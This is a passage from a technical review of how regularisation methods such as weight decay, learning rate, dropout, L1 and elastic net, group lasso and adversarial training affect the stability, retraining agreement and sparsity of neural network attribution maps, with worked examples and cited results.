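The combined network also had steadier maps under other attribution methods. The correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.76 for gradient times input, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients, from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. Dombrowski and colleagues report that weight decay helped all of these methods when they varied it separately. Guided backpropagation's high starting correlation is not a reason to prefer it. Its maps barely depend on the network's weights, and a method that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph will give similar maps for the photograph and a slightly noisy copy.

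### Shapley values and other removal methods

Shapley values and LIME do not use gradients, so their steadiness depends on how fast the output itself can change. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee derived a bound from the network's Lipschitz constant K, the smallest number for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le K\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs.

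Suppose the method replaces absent features with fixed baseline values. The replaced features are then identical for x and x′, so the output for any chosen group of present features changes by at most K‖x − x′‖. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs and can change by at most twice as much. Combining all d features gives

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert\le 2\sqrt d\,K\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

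where φ is the list of Shapley values. For a rectifier network, K is at most the product of the layers' weight norms. Shrinking three layers by 10% multiplies this product by $0.9^3=0.73$, so weight decay lowers the bound here as well.

The bound is larger if the method fills in absent features with values that are plausible given the others. K then becomes K + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output and M measures how fast the distribution of the absent features changes with the present ones. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M ≈ 1.54. If the output is a probability, B is 1 and the extra term is about 3.1. Weight decay cannot reduce this term, because it comes from the data. If one feature is an exact copy of another, the bound is infinite, although the researchers found that the real changes were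 far smaller.

To check the theory, they trained a logistic regression on four artificial features and multiplied its coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2. The largest changes in the Shapley values grew in proportion to the factor, as expected from the bound. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same number changes the model's confidence but not the relative weights of its features, so a smaller distance between two sets of Shapley values may mean only that all the scores are smaller.

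Lin and colleagues then varied weight decay on four real datasets. They mainly measured the raw distance between attributions, which depends on both their scale and their direction, but they also reported correlations for two of the datasets.

| Data | Network | Values of λ | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, 11 chemical measurements | Three hidden layers of 128 units | 0, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 | Distance and correlation |
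| MNIST handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | 0, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 | Distance and correlation |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.0075, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 | Distance |
| Imagenette, ten classes of larger photographs | ResNet-50, pre-trained | 0.005, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 | Distance |

On the wine data they calculated Shapley values exactly, using all 2,048 subsets of features. On the images they scored square patches instead of single pixels and estimated the values from 10,000 or 20,000 random subsets. They added random perturbations of four sizes.

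On all four datasets, distances between Shapley values tended to fall as weight decay increased. Accuracy fell on Imagenette at the highest levels of weight decay but changed little on the other three datasets. Results were similar for LIME on the wine and MNIST data, and for occlusion, which removes one feature or patch at a time, on all four datasets.

The correlations on the wine and MNIST data also improved, so the pattern of the scores became steadier on those datasets. The evidence from the two ResNets is weaker, because a reduction in distance could come from lower confidence and neither experiment included a network without decay. The networks were also trained with Adam, so if the decay was part of the loss, its strengths are not comparable with those in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Dombrowski and colleagues.

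Shapley values respond to what the network has learned. When Lin and colleagues randomised the whole wine network, the correlation between the new and original Shapley values fell to nearly zero. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, it was still about 0.5. So if Shapley values stay steady when the input is perturbed, it is less likely to be merely because they ignore the weights.

### The learning rate can matter more

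The experiments so far used random noise, but the theoretical bounds apply to any perturbation, including the worst one. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, searched for the small perturbation that changes the direction of the map most. They scaled each map h to length 1 before comparing it with the perturbed map h′:

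$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\left\lVert\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}-\frac{h'}{\lVert h'\rVert}\right\rVert=2\sin(\alpha/2)$$

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is its largest permitted size and α is the angle between the two maps. The search also included a small penalty for changing the network's output. This measure avoids the problem of scale because halving every gradient does not change it.

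They proposed using ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable. With a high learning rate, training cannot settle where the loss curves steeply as the weights change, because each update would overshoot. In an idealised setting, a standard measure of this curvature can be at most 2/η at learning rate η, so raising η from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 400 to 4.

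The second step connects sensitivity to weights with sensitivity to inputs. A unit that multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2 gives 6, and raising either number by 1% gives 6.06. So if small changes to a network's weights barely affect its output, small changes to its inputs will tend to have little effect too. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this for networks near the end of training, under several assumptions. One is that a ratio of signal strength to sensitivity within the layers does not fall as the learning rate rises, which they checked in a small network trained on MNIST. The argument does not cover optimisers such as Adam.

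They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on Imagenette and stopped each run at about the same training loss. The table gives the sensitivity of gradient maps, averaged over 500 images.

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.005 | 77% | 0.61 |
| Learning rate 0.5 | 83% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
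| Softplus substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 |

A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36° between the maps, and 0.10 to about 6°. The higher learning rate did as well as the penalty on input gradients, and the penalty made training about four times slower. Substituting Softplus after training (last row) produced almost perfectly steady maps, but the network was no better than guessing among ten classes, so accuracy matters in such a comparison.

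Many practitioners would see a smaller improvement over their own settings than over this baseline. The higher learning rate also raised accuracy by six points, so someone who had tuned the learning rate for accuracy might already be using a value closer to 0.5 than to 0.005.

The effect was smaller in other tests. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the sensitivity of gradient maps fell from 0.35 to 0.24, but the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.11 to 0.14. With random noise instead of worst-case perturbations, the sensitivity of ResNet-50's gradient maps on Imagenette fell from 0.23 to 0.15.

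None of the networks in these comparisons had an L2 penalty. Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried L2 regularisation and report that it affected curvature, but that a learning rate near the edge of stability had by far the larger effect. They give no figures, so we can't tell how much the strength of the penalty matters at a fixed learning rate.

Their result offers another explanation for the ResNet results of Lin and colleagues. ResNets contain batch normalisation, where weight decay raises the effective learning rate. Stronger decay may have made the attributions more stable by raising this rate rather than by lowering a bound on the Lipschitz constant. This explanation is tentative because those networks were trained with Adam.

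### Attention maps behave differently

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and their attention layers calculate attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on the others. Some researchers display these weights as an explanation. A softmax usually makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues show that how stable such maps are depends on how concentrated the attention can become. No perturbation can change the map much if a layer must spread its attention almost evenly over 196 patches, but a perturbation may be able to move the attention to another patch if the layer can put nearly all of it on one. High learning rates made attention more concentrated, so the maps could change more.

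In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, the higher learning rate reduced the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.11 to 0.07. Sensitivity stayed at 0.14 for the final layer's attention map, but rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for the average over layers and from 0.12 to 0.35 for attention rollout, which combines attention across successive layers. On CIFAR-10, sensitivity fell for the final layer and rose for rollout.

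With the softmax normalisation removed, the higher learning rate did make some attention maps steadier. On Imagenette, the sensitivity of the final layer's map fell from 0.47 to 0.33 and that of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. But the final layer's map was still less steady than in either softmax network, and a method that combines attention with gradients became more sensitive. Steadier gradient maps don't guarantee steadier attention maps, so an engineer who shows users attention maps needs to test those maps directly.

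### Dropout and L1

None of these three studies tested dropout or an L1 penalty. Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that L1 may have a similar effect to weight decay because it also reduces weight norms. The sum of the absolute weights is never smaller than the Frobenius norm, so keeping the sum low limits the curvature bound, though less tightly than weight decay does. For example, four weights of 1 and a single weight of 4 have the same absolute sum, and so the same L1 penalty, but their Frobenius norms are 2 and 4, so the single weight allows more curvature.

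L1 could also make part of a map more stable by setting all the first-layer weights of an input to zero. That input's gradient is then zero for every example, so noise cannot change its score. This could matter for tables of measurements, where each input has its own weights. It is less relevant to convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image.

The best theoretical reason to expect steadier maps from dropout is that input dropout weakens interactions between inputs. It may therefore reduce the off-diagonal entries of the input Hessian, which measure how one input's score changes with the value of another. In the example $f=x_1x_2$, changing the first input altered the score of the second, and weaker interactions would make that change smaller. But dropout does not necessarily reduce the diagonal entries, which measure how an input's score changes with its own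 value.

Löffler and colleagues reported stability scores for dropout and L1, but these scores compare different examples of the same class, so they do not establish whether explanations change less when an input is slightly perturbed. Researchers could test this directly by training several networks at each drop rate and each L1 strength, with the learning rate fixed, and switching dropout off when computing the explanation maps. They could then correlate the maps of clean and noisy inputs, comparing only networks of similar accuracy.

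## Do explanations agree when the network is retrained?

Retraining the same architecture from different random starting weights may produce a network whose explanations rank the features differently, even if the first network's maps are steady under noise. Of the three regularisers, dropout has the best evidence for reducing this disagreement. In a 2020 study of gene activity, a dropout rate of 10% raised the median correlation between retrained networks' importance scores from 0.74 to 0.91, with almost no loss of accuracy. An L2 penalty stabilises linear models but is not guaranteed to stabilise deep networks, and an L1 penalty can make the disagreement worse.

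### Equally accurate networks with different explanations

Explanations can differ between training runs when the data allow more than one good way to make a prediction. If two inputs always match, like the two thermometers, the random starting weights may determine which one the network uses.

The problem is most serious when scientists treat an explanation as a finding about the world. A biologist might train a network to recognise a disease and then spend a year studying its highest-scoring genes. If a second training run would have ranked other genes highest, the choice of genes depended partly on the random seed. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that, in networks trained on several kinds of molecular data, some molecules ranked near the top in one run and near the bottom in another. The selected features remained about equally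 useful to a simpler model, which suggests that many were interchangeable.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that explains networks trained on data from online courses, found that feature importance varied greatly when the training seed changed. Changing the explanation method's own seed had a much smaller effect, and almost none for two of the courses. Repeating the explanation method on a single network therefore does not solve the problem of explanations changing when the network is retrained.

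Conclusions about groups of features can be more repeatable than conclusions about single features. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared gradient explanations across four training runs of networks that plan vehicle routes. Pairs of runs agreed on the most important location about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 81% to 99% of the time for some designs and about 63% for others.

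Dropout adds randomness to training, but this does not seem to be the main reason explanations disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied each source of randomness separately among networks of nearly equal accuracy. The top-scoring features generally overlapped more when only the dropout masks or the order of the data changed than when the starting weights changed. This compares different random draws of dropout, so it does not show whether a higher drop rate improves agreement.

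### Why L1 can switch between correlated features

In linear regression, an L2 penalty always gives a single best solution. An L1 penalty allows any split of the weight between exact copies of an input, as in the earlier example. With near-copies, the L1 solution is usually unique, but a small change in the data can move the weight from one input to the other.

Suppose two inputs each have a mean square of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. In sample A, the average product of input and target is 1.90 for the first input and 1.88 for the second. In sample B, the two figures are reversed. Samples of a few hundred examples commonly differ this much by chance. The table gives the weights on the two inputs when each penalty has a strength of 0.5.

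| Training | Weights, sample A | Weights, sample B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.65 and 0 | 0 and 1.65 |
| L2 | 0.78 and 0.74 | 0.74 and 0.78 |
| L1 and L2 together | 0.68 and 0.64 | 0.64 and 0.68 |

The two L1 models make nearly the same predictions, but their saliency maps highlight entirely different inputs. With L2, the ranking of the inputs also reverses, but their scores barely change, so a reader can see that the inputs are about equally important.

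Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved a worst-case version of this for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. They used *uniform stability*, which measures how much the loss on any possible test case can change when one training example is removed. If $f_S$ is the model trained on a set S of m examples and $f_{S\setminus i}$ is the model trained without example i, the method has stability $\beta_m$ if

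$$|\ell(f_S,z)-\ell(f_{S\setminus i},z)|\le\beta_m$$

for every training set, every removed example and every test case z. For L2-penalised regression, $\beta_m$ shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so each example matters less as the data grow. For the lasso, it need not shrink at all.

Their proof uses duplicated features. In 100 ordinary examples, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the target is $2x_1$. One further example has $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ and a target of 0. With an L1 strength of 0.5, the model puts a weight of about 1.75 on $x_1$ and none on $x_2$, because any weight on $x_2$ would cause an error on the further example. If that example is removed, putting the whole 1.75 on $x_2$ is just as good, so the prediction for it can jump from 0 to 1.75 and the saliency map can switch from the first input to the second. Adding a million ordinary examples would not prevent this. With an L2 penalty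 of the same strength, removing the example moves the prediction only from 0.789 to 0.800, and with 1,000 ordinary examples the change is about ten times smaller.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not imply that removing an example will change most L1 maps. The damaging example has to break the pattern that the other examples share. The outcome also depends on how the solver chooses among tied solutions, although splitting the weight evenly would only roughly halve the change in the prediction. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (2012), by the same three researchers, extended the result from the lasso to sparse learning algorithms in general, showing that sparsity conflicts with stability.

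### The elastic net as a remedy

The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties, which removes the tie that the proof depends on. Zou and Hastie proposed it partly because of genetic datasets, which often had thousands of genes but fewer than 100 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway can be highly correlated, and the lasso tends to select one gene from such a group arbitrarily. It also cannot select more genes than there are samples, however many are relevant.

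Zou and Hastie proved a limit on how far the weights of two correlated inputs can differ. For inputs scaled so that their squares sum to 1, and weights with the same sign,

$$\frac{|w_i-w_j|}{\sum_k|y_k|}\le\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the inputs, $\lambda_2$ is the strength of the L2 term and the $y_k$ are the target values. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the right-hand side from $0.45/\lambda_2$ to $0.14/\lambda_2$. The bound applies before a final step that multiplies all the weights by $1+\lambda_2$ to undo some of the shrinkage, which does not affect their ranking.

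The elastic net can still set the weights of irrelevant inputs to zero, but it selects relevant inputs less sparsely than L1 alone, so an explanation includes several members of a correlated group instead of one. A biologist choosing genes to study would probably find the longer list more useful, because it shows which genes are hard to distinguish using the data.

### Why the L2 guarantee fails in deep networks

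A deep network can have many good solutions even with an L2 penalty, partly because its inputs affect the output through chains of weights. Suppose a signal can reach the output through either of two hidden units, and is multiplied by two weights on each route. A total effect of 1 through one route needs weights of 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 2. Sending half the effect through each route needs four weights of about 0.71, whose squares also add up to 2. The L2 penalty is therefore the same for both solutions, just as an L1 penalty is the same however a weight is split between exact copies of an input.

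With three weights in each route, the L2 penalty is lower for a single route (3) than for an even split (about 3.8). This calculation applies to linear units and to rectifiers that stay active. An engineer therefore can't assume that L2 regularisation will share credit evenly among a network's hidden units, as it does in regression.

### Dropout in biologically structured networks

*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) reports this kind of switching in networks whose hidden nodes represent particular proteins or genes. The connections follow regulatory relationships recorded in biological databases, and the inputs are gene activity levels in single cells. To score a node, Fortelny and Bock moved its output up and down by 0.001 and measured the effect on the predicted probability. This score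 is essentially the absolute value of a gradient attribution for the hidden node.

They first tested the method on 2,000 simulated cells, using a network with two redundant nodes that both received predictive inputs. They trained it 90 times for each setting, always with an L2 penalty. Without dropout, the two nodes' scores had a correlation of −0.79 across training runs, so when one node was important, the other usually was not. With a drop rate of 30% on the hidden nodes, the correlation was 0.99. Dropout could remove either node at any training step, which pushed the network to use both.

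The figure of 0.99 compares the two nodes with each other, so both scores could still be high in one run and low in the next. However, Fortelny and Bock also report that dropout made the scores less variable and improved the overall correlation between runs.

The researchers measured agreement between runs directly on real data. The task was to tell from gene activity whether a T cell, a type of immune cell, had been stimulated through its receptor. The data covered 1,735 cells, and they again trained 90 networks at each drop rate.

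| Drop rate | Median correlation between runs | Middle half of the correlations | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.737 | 0.608 to 0.854 | 0.984 |
| 10% | 0.912 | 0.814 to 0.961 | 0.982 |

Most of the gain came between dropout rates of 0 and 10%, and rates up to 30% had little effect on prediction. The stated rate is an upper limit for some nodes. The researchers never dropped nodes with only one onward connection and limited the rate for nodes with two or three, because the biological network is so sparse that training failed without these restrictions.

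This is strong evidence for small drop rates in this kind of network, because it comes from many training runs and accuracy hardly changed. It is less certain that the result extends to ordinary saliency maps. The scores describe hidden nodes with fixed biological identities, which can be compared directly between runs. In an ordinary network, hidden unit 12 in one run need not correspond to hidden unit 12 in another.

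The simulations also tested whether the scores reflected known differences in importance. Three hidden nodes each received several predictive genes, and three others received only one. Without dropout on the inputs, the scores did not separate the two groups. With input dropout, the scores separated them clearly, even after the researchers rewired some of the connections at random. This is probably because a node with one useful gene loses its whole signal when dropout removes that gene, while a node with several keeps most of it.

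### Similar representations and similar maps

The largest experiment on drop rates in image networks compares internal representations instead of saliency maps. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained 90 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, ten at each of nine drop rates from 0 to 0.8. Networks with the same drop rate differed only in their starting weights.

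Hidden units in one such network have no fixed counterparts in another, so the researchers compared distances between images. They recorded a layer's activations for 1,000 test images and calculated how different the activations were for each pair, which gave 499,500 distances per network. *Representational consistency* is the squared correlation between two networks' lists of distances. It is 100% if the same pairs of images are similar, and the same pairs different, in both networks.

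In the final convolutional layer, consistency averaged 44% without dropout. It peaked at 64.7% with a drop rate of 0.6 and fell at higher rates. The two percentages correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.66 and 0.80. Leaving dropout on at test time and averaging the distances from ten passes raised the peak slightly, to 67.8%.

Mehrer and colleagues traced the rise and fall to how the networks group images. Even without dropout, the average positions of the ten classes were similar across networks, with a consistency of 88%. The networks differed mainly in where they placed individual images within a class. Dropout pulled images closer to their class average, which made the networks more alike. At a drop rate of 0.8, the consistency of the class averages fell to 74%, so tighter grouping no longer helped.

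Standard regularisation does not eliminate the differences. Mehrer and colleagues also trained ten copies of AlexNet, a larger image network, with a drop rate of 0.5 and weight decay of 0.0005. The least consistent layer had a consistency of 62%. They recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and drawing conclusions from a group instead of one network.

Networks with high representational consistency can still have different saliency maps. Suppose two inputs are always equal, and one network's hidden unit computes $2x_1$ while another's computes $2x_2$. The activations are identical for every example, so representational consistency is perfect, but the gradient is nonzero only for $x_1$ in the first network and only for $x_2$ in the second. We therefore can't infer from dropout's effect on the grouping of images whether the networks rely on the same pixels.

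A large change in representation can also leave the maps mostly unchanged. In *Recognizing protected and anthropogenic patterns in landscapes using interpretable machine learning*, Stomberg, Leonhardt and colleagues (2023) trained a network of about 2 million parameters to distinguish protected land from land shaped by people in satellite images of Norway, Sweden and Finland. An intermediate layer gave each pixel three activation values. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01 confined these values to a narrow, tube-like region, but the Grad-CAM maps kept their basic appearance and changed mainly in intensity.

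This is weak evidence that weight decay leaves explanations unchanged. Stomberg and colleagues compared the maps by eye, and they compared different penalty strengths, not repeated runs at one strength. They had also averaged the attributions of pixels with similar activations across the whole training set, which makes maps more uniform and could have hidden some differences.

### Leaving out the explained example

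A network may give an unusual explanation for an image because it has memorised that image. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, designed a retraining measure that detects this. They divide the data into five parts and train five networks, leaving out a different part each time. For each image, they compare the explanation map from the network trained without it with the maps from the four trained on it. They use only pairs in which both networks classify the image correctly.

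The distance between two maps is 1 minus the absolute rank correlation of their scores. The measure, mean generalisability or MeGe, is

$$\text{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\text{average distance}}$$

and higher is better. With this distance, MeGe can't fall below 0.5, but some published scores for ImageNet photographs are as low as 0.36, so those scores must use a different scale.

A method that produced the same map regardless of what the network had learned would get a perfect MeGe. Fel and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative consistency (ReCo), to test whether maps differ more when two networks disagree about the class than when both are right. ReCo is 1 if a single distance threshold separates the two cases perfectly and 0 if no threshold helps. Fel and colleagues also warn that multiplying by the input can inflate MeGe, because the same image then shapes both maps.

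Both measures fell when the researchers added noise to a network's weights after training, or trained it on data with up to 30% wrong labels, but a standard faithfulness score barely changed. An explanation can faithfully describe a network that has learned an unusual rule, and retraining can show that other networks don't learn it.

Fel and colleagues' main experiments compared ordinary ResNet-18 networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the distance the input moves. These experiments did not vary dropout, L1 or L2. On CIFAR-10, at similar accuracy, the constrained networks had a higher MeGe for every explanation method except Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for the gradient but only from 0.64 to 0.67 for Grad-CAM, and fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++. Weight decay lowers an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant but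 does not enforce a fixed limit, so it may not bring the same benefit.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the drop rate or penalty strength affects attribution agreement across seeds. The recent work shows how large the disagreement can be, but the evidence on dropout still comes mainly from the two 2020 experiments.

### When retrained networks agree for the wrong reason

Retrained copies of one architecture share its biases, so their agreement does not show that an explanation is true of the world. Fortelny and Bock showed this with a simulated network in which every input was equally informative. One upper node connected to eight lower nodes and another to two. The better-connected node received a higher score although the data gave no reason to prefer it, and more training runs would have repeated the error.

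They corrected for the network's structure by training the same network on artificial data in which all genes were equally predictive, then looking for nodes whose scores on the real data differed from their scores on the artificial data. Without this correction, the structure would have dominated the results in the T cell study.

The choice of model can have a similar effect outside biology. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared attributions on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have very different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type, but much less between models of different types, such as a linear model and one based on decision trees. A scientist who finds that the same gene is important in ten retrained networks should also check whether it is important in a different type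 of model.

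## Do the penalties make explanations sparse?

A saliency map that highlights a few inputs is quicker to read than one that highlights hundreds. An L1 penalty makes explanations shorter in a linear model but has little effect in a deep network, because most inputs keep some route to the output even when nearly all the weights are zero. Penalties that group all the weights leaving an input can remove that input altogether, and adversarial training makes the saliency maps of image networks sparser. Ordinary dropout should spread the map over more inputs, but in the one direct measurement it did so only slightly.

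### Why sparse weights can leave a full map

In a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=v\cdot\sigma(Wx)$, the gradient for input j is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=\sum_k v_k\,\sigma'(z_k)\,W_{kj},\qquad z=Wx$$

The sum has one term for each hidden unit, so a single nonzero weight $W_{kj}$ is enough to give input j a score whenever unit k is active and affects the output. Unless the terms cancel or some hidden units never affect the output, an input is missing from every saliency map only if all its outgoing weights are zero.

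An input rarely loses all its weights by chance. If a network has 100 hidden units and a random 90% of its first-layer weights are zero, the probability that a given input has no weights left is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. The average input keeps ten. Even with 99% of the weights at zero, only 37% of the inputs would lose all of theirs.

Training gives a similar result, although it does not place zeros at random. In *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016) trained networks with 400 units in the first hidden layer on the 784-pixel MNIST digits. They counted very small weights as zero and averaged the results over 25 runs.

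| Penalty | First-layer weights at zero | Inputs still in use | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 60% | 676 | 98% |
| L1 | 91% | 658 | 97% |
| Sparse group lasso | 96% | 582 | 97% |

The L1 networks had less than a quarter as many nonzero first-layer weights as the L2 networks, but used only 18 fewer pixels. Many of the discarded pixels probably lie in the margin, which is blank in almost every image. Gradient times input already gives a blank pixel a score of zero, so discarding it does not reduce the number of nonzero scores. On a dataset whose 48 inputs are measurements from electric motors, L1 set about half the first-layer weights to zero but removed almost no inputs.

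Most studies of attribution sparsity use the Gini index, which ignores the overall scale of the scores. If $a_{(1)},\dots,a_{(d)}$ are the absolute scores from smallest to largest,

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{a_{(k)}}{\sum_i a_i}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

Four equal scores give 0, two equal scores and two zeros give 0.5, and one nonzero score out of four gives 0.75. With thousands of pixels, the maximum is close to 1.

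Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, used this index to test whether removing weights makes maps sparser. They repeatedly deleted the smallest weights of a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette and retrained the rest. Accuracy was about 84% both before pruning and with 70% of the weights removed. The sparsity of gradient maps peaked when about 10% of the weights were gone, and that of Integrated Gradients maps at about 20%. At 50% to 70%, the background noise began to return. If zero weights led directly to sparse maps, the index should have kept rising, although pruning is not the same as training with L1.

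Zero weights are a poor guide to how many inputs a saliency map will highlight, but they may still help someone trace connections inside a network, which weight-sparse transformers are designed to make easier.

### Penalties that remove whole inputs

The remedy is to treat all the weights leaving one input as a group. If $W_j$ is the list of K weights from input j to the first hidden layer, the group lasso adds

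$$\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{K}\,\lVert W_j\rVert_2$$

to the loss, where $\lVert W_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the group. As with L1, the pull does not fade as the weights shrink, so it can bring the whole group to zero together.

Suppose two inputs feed two hidden units, and two of the four weights are 1 while the others are 0. The L1 penalty is proportional to 2 wherever the zeros are. Without the common factor $\sqrt K$, the group penalty is 2 if each input has one nonzero weight, but 1.41 if one input has both. It therefore favours networks that use fewer inputs. The sparse group lasso in the table adds an ordinary L1 term, which also removes single weights from the remaining groups.

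Input selection needs the penalty only on the first layer, and *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) applies it there. In a rectifier network, later layers also need some limit, because halving the first layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights halves the penalty without changing the function. Scardapane and colleagues limit later layers by also penalising the weights that leave hidden units.

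Another weakness of group lasso is that it shrinks the weights of useful inputs as well as useless ones, and the network tends to keep some unimportant inputs to compensate. *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (Luo and Halabi, 2023) describes this problem and replaces group lasso with a concave penalty, which shrinks a group's weights less as they grow.

LassoNet, a network designed for selecting inputs, links each input to a single controlling weight. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output, so that $f(x)=\theta\cdot x+g_W(x)$, where $g_W$ is an ordinary network. Training then solves

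$$\min_{\theta,W}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,W)+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |W_{kj}|\le M|\theta_j|\ \text{for every } k$$

With the default M = 10, an input whose direct weight is 0.02 cannot have a first-layer weight above 0.2. When L1 brings the direct weight to zero, all the input's other weights must be zero too, so the input cannot appear in any saliency map. Training starts with a network that uses every input and gradually raises λ, so one run gives a series of networks that use fewer and fewer inputs.

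The loss in accuracy from using fewer inputs depends on how redundant the inputs are. Lemhadri and colleagues selected 50 inputs and trained a new network on those alone. On smartphone sensor data with 561 inputs, accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 85.3% using all the inputs. On recordings of spoken letters with 617 inputs, it fell from 95.3% to 88.5%. In an experiment with 13 real housing variables and 13 columns of random noise, the network with the lowest test error used 12 of the real variables and one column of noise.

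These methods produce *global* sparsity, meaning that the network ignores the same inputs for every example. That suits a table of laboratory measurements, where dropping a column can also save the cost of measuring it. It is less useful for photographs, because the object's position varies between images and, as Lemhadri and colleagues point out, so does the meaning of a given pixel.

A short list of selected inputs can also change when the network is retrained. In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained LassoNet on digits whose colour was misleadingly related to their class. They measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.456, which for selections of 100 inputs means about 63 in common. Adding adversarial training raised it to 0.519,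 or about 68 in common.

### Making the map itself sparse

For images, a more useful goal is a map that is sparse for each example but can highlight different pixels in different examples. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared an L1 penalty with adversarial training that could change each input by up to ε. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients compared with an unregularised model, and how many percentage points of accuracy it lost.

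| Data | Model | Rise with L1 (accuracy lost) | Rise with adversarial training (accuracy lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 (2.6) | 0.06 (2.5) |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.15 (0.1) | 0.17 (0.9) |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.004 (0.4) | 0.06 (0.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.008 (3.4) | 0.06 (4.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.022 (1.5) | 0.081 (0.6) |

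L1 did almost as well as adversarial training in logistic regression but much worse in the convolutional networks. Results with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, were similar on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The two methods did not reduce accuracy by exactly the same amount, but Chalasani and colleagues also varied the strength of each and found that adversarial training gave the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity on the four datasets they plotted.

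The logistic regression results are simple to explain because the model has only one layer of weights. Each input's Integrated Gradients score is proportional to $(x_i-x'_i)w_i$, so a zero weight gives a zero score. Adversarial training also acts much like an L1 penalty here. The worst perturbation moves each input by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the score for the correct class by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With weights of 2 and −1 and ε = 0.1, the score falls by 0.3. The model can reduce this drop by setting the weights to zero on inputs that contribute little to its predictions.

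In a deep network, the damage depends on the input gradients instead of on individual weights. For small perturbations, the largest possible increase in the loss is approximately

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i\delta_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}=\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training puts an L1 penalty on the gradient map because the possible rise in the loss depends on the sum of the gradients' absolute values. If the gradients for three pixels are 3, −1 and 0, and each pixel can move by 0.1, the loss can rise by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0) = 0.4. With the usual classification loss, the gradient map for the loss has the same pattern as the one for the probability of the correct class, so the saliency map also becomes sparser. An L1 penalty on the weights affects this pattern only indirectly.

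*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) generalised this into a duality, in which each limit on the perturbation corresponds to a particular penalty on the map. A separate limit for each pixel gives the L1 penalty above. A limit on the length of the perturbation within each patch gives a group penalty, which favours maps that highlight whole patches. Replacing the fixed limit with a penalty on large perturbations gives an elastic net penalty on the gradients.

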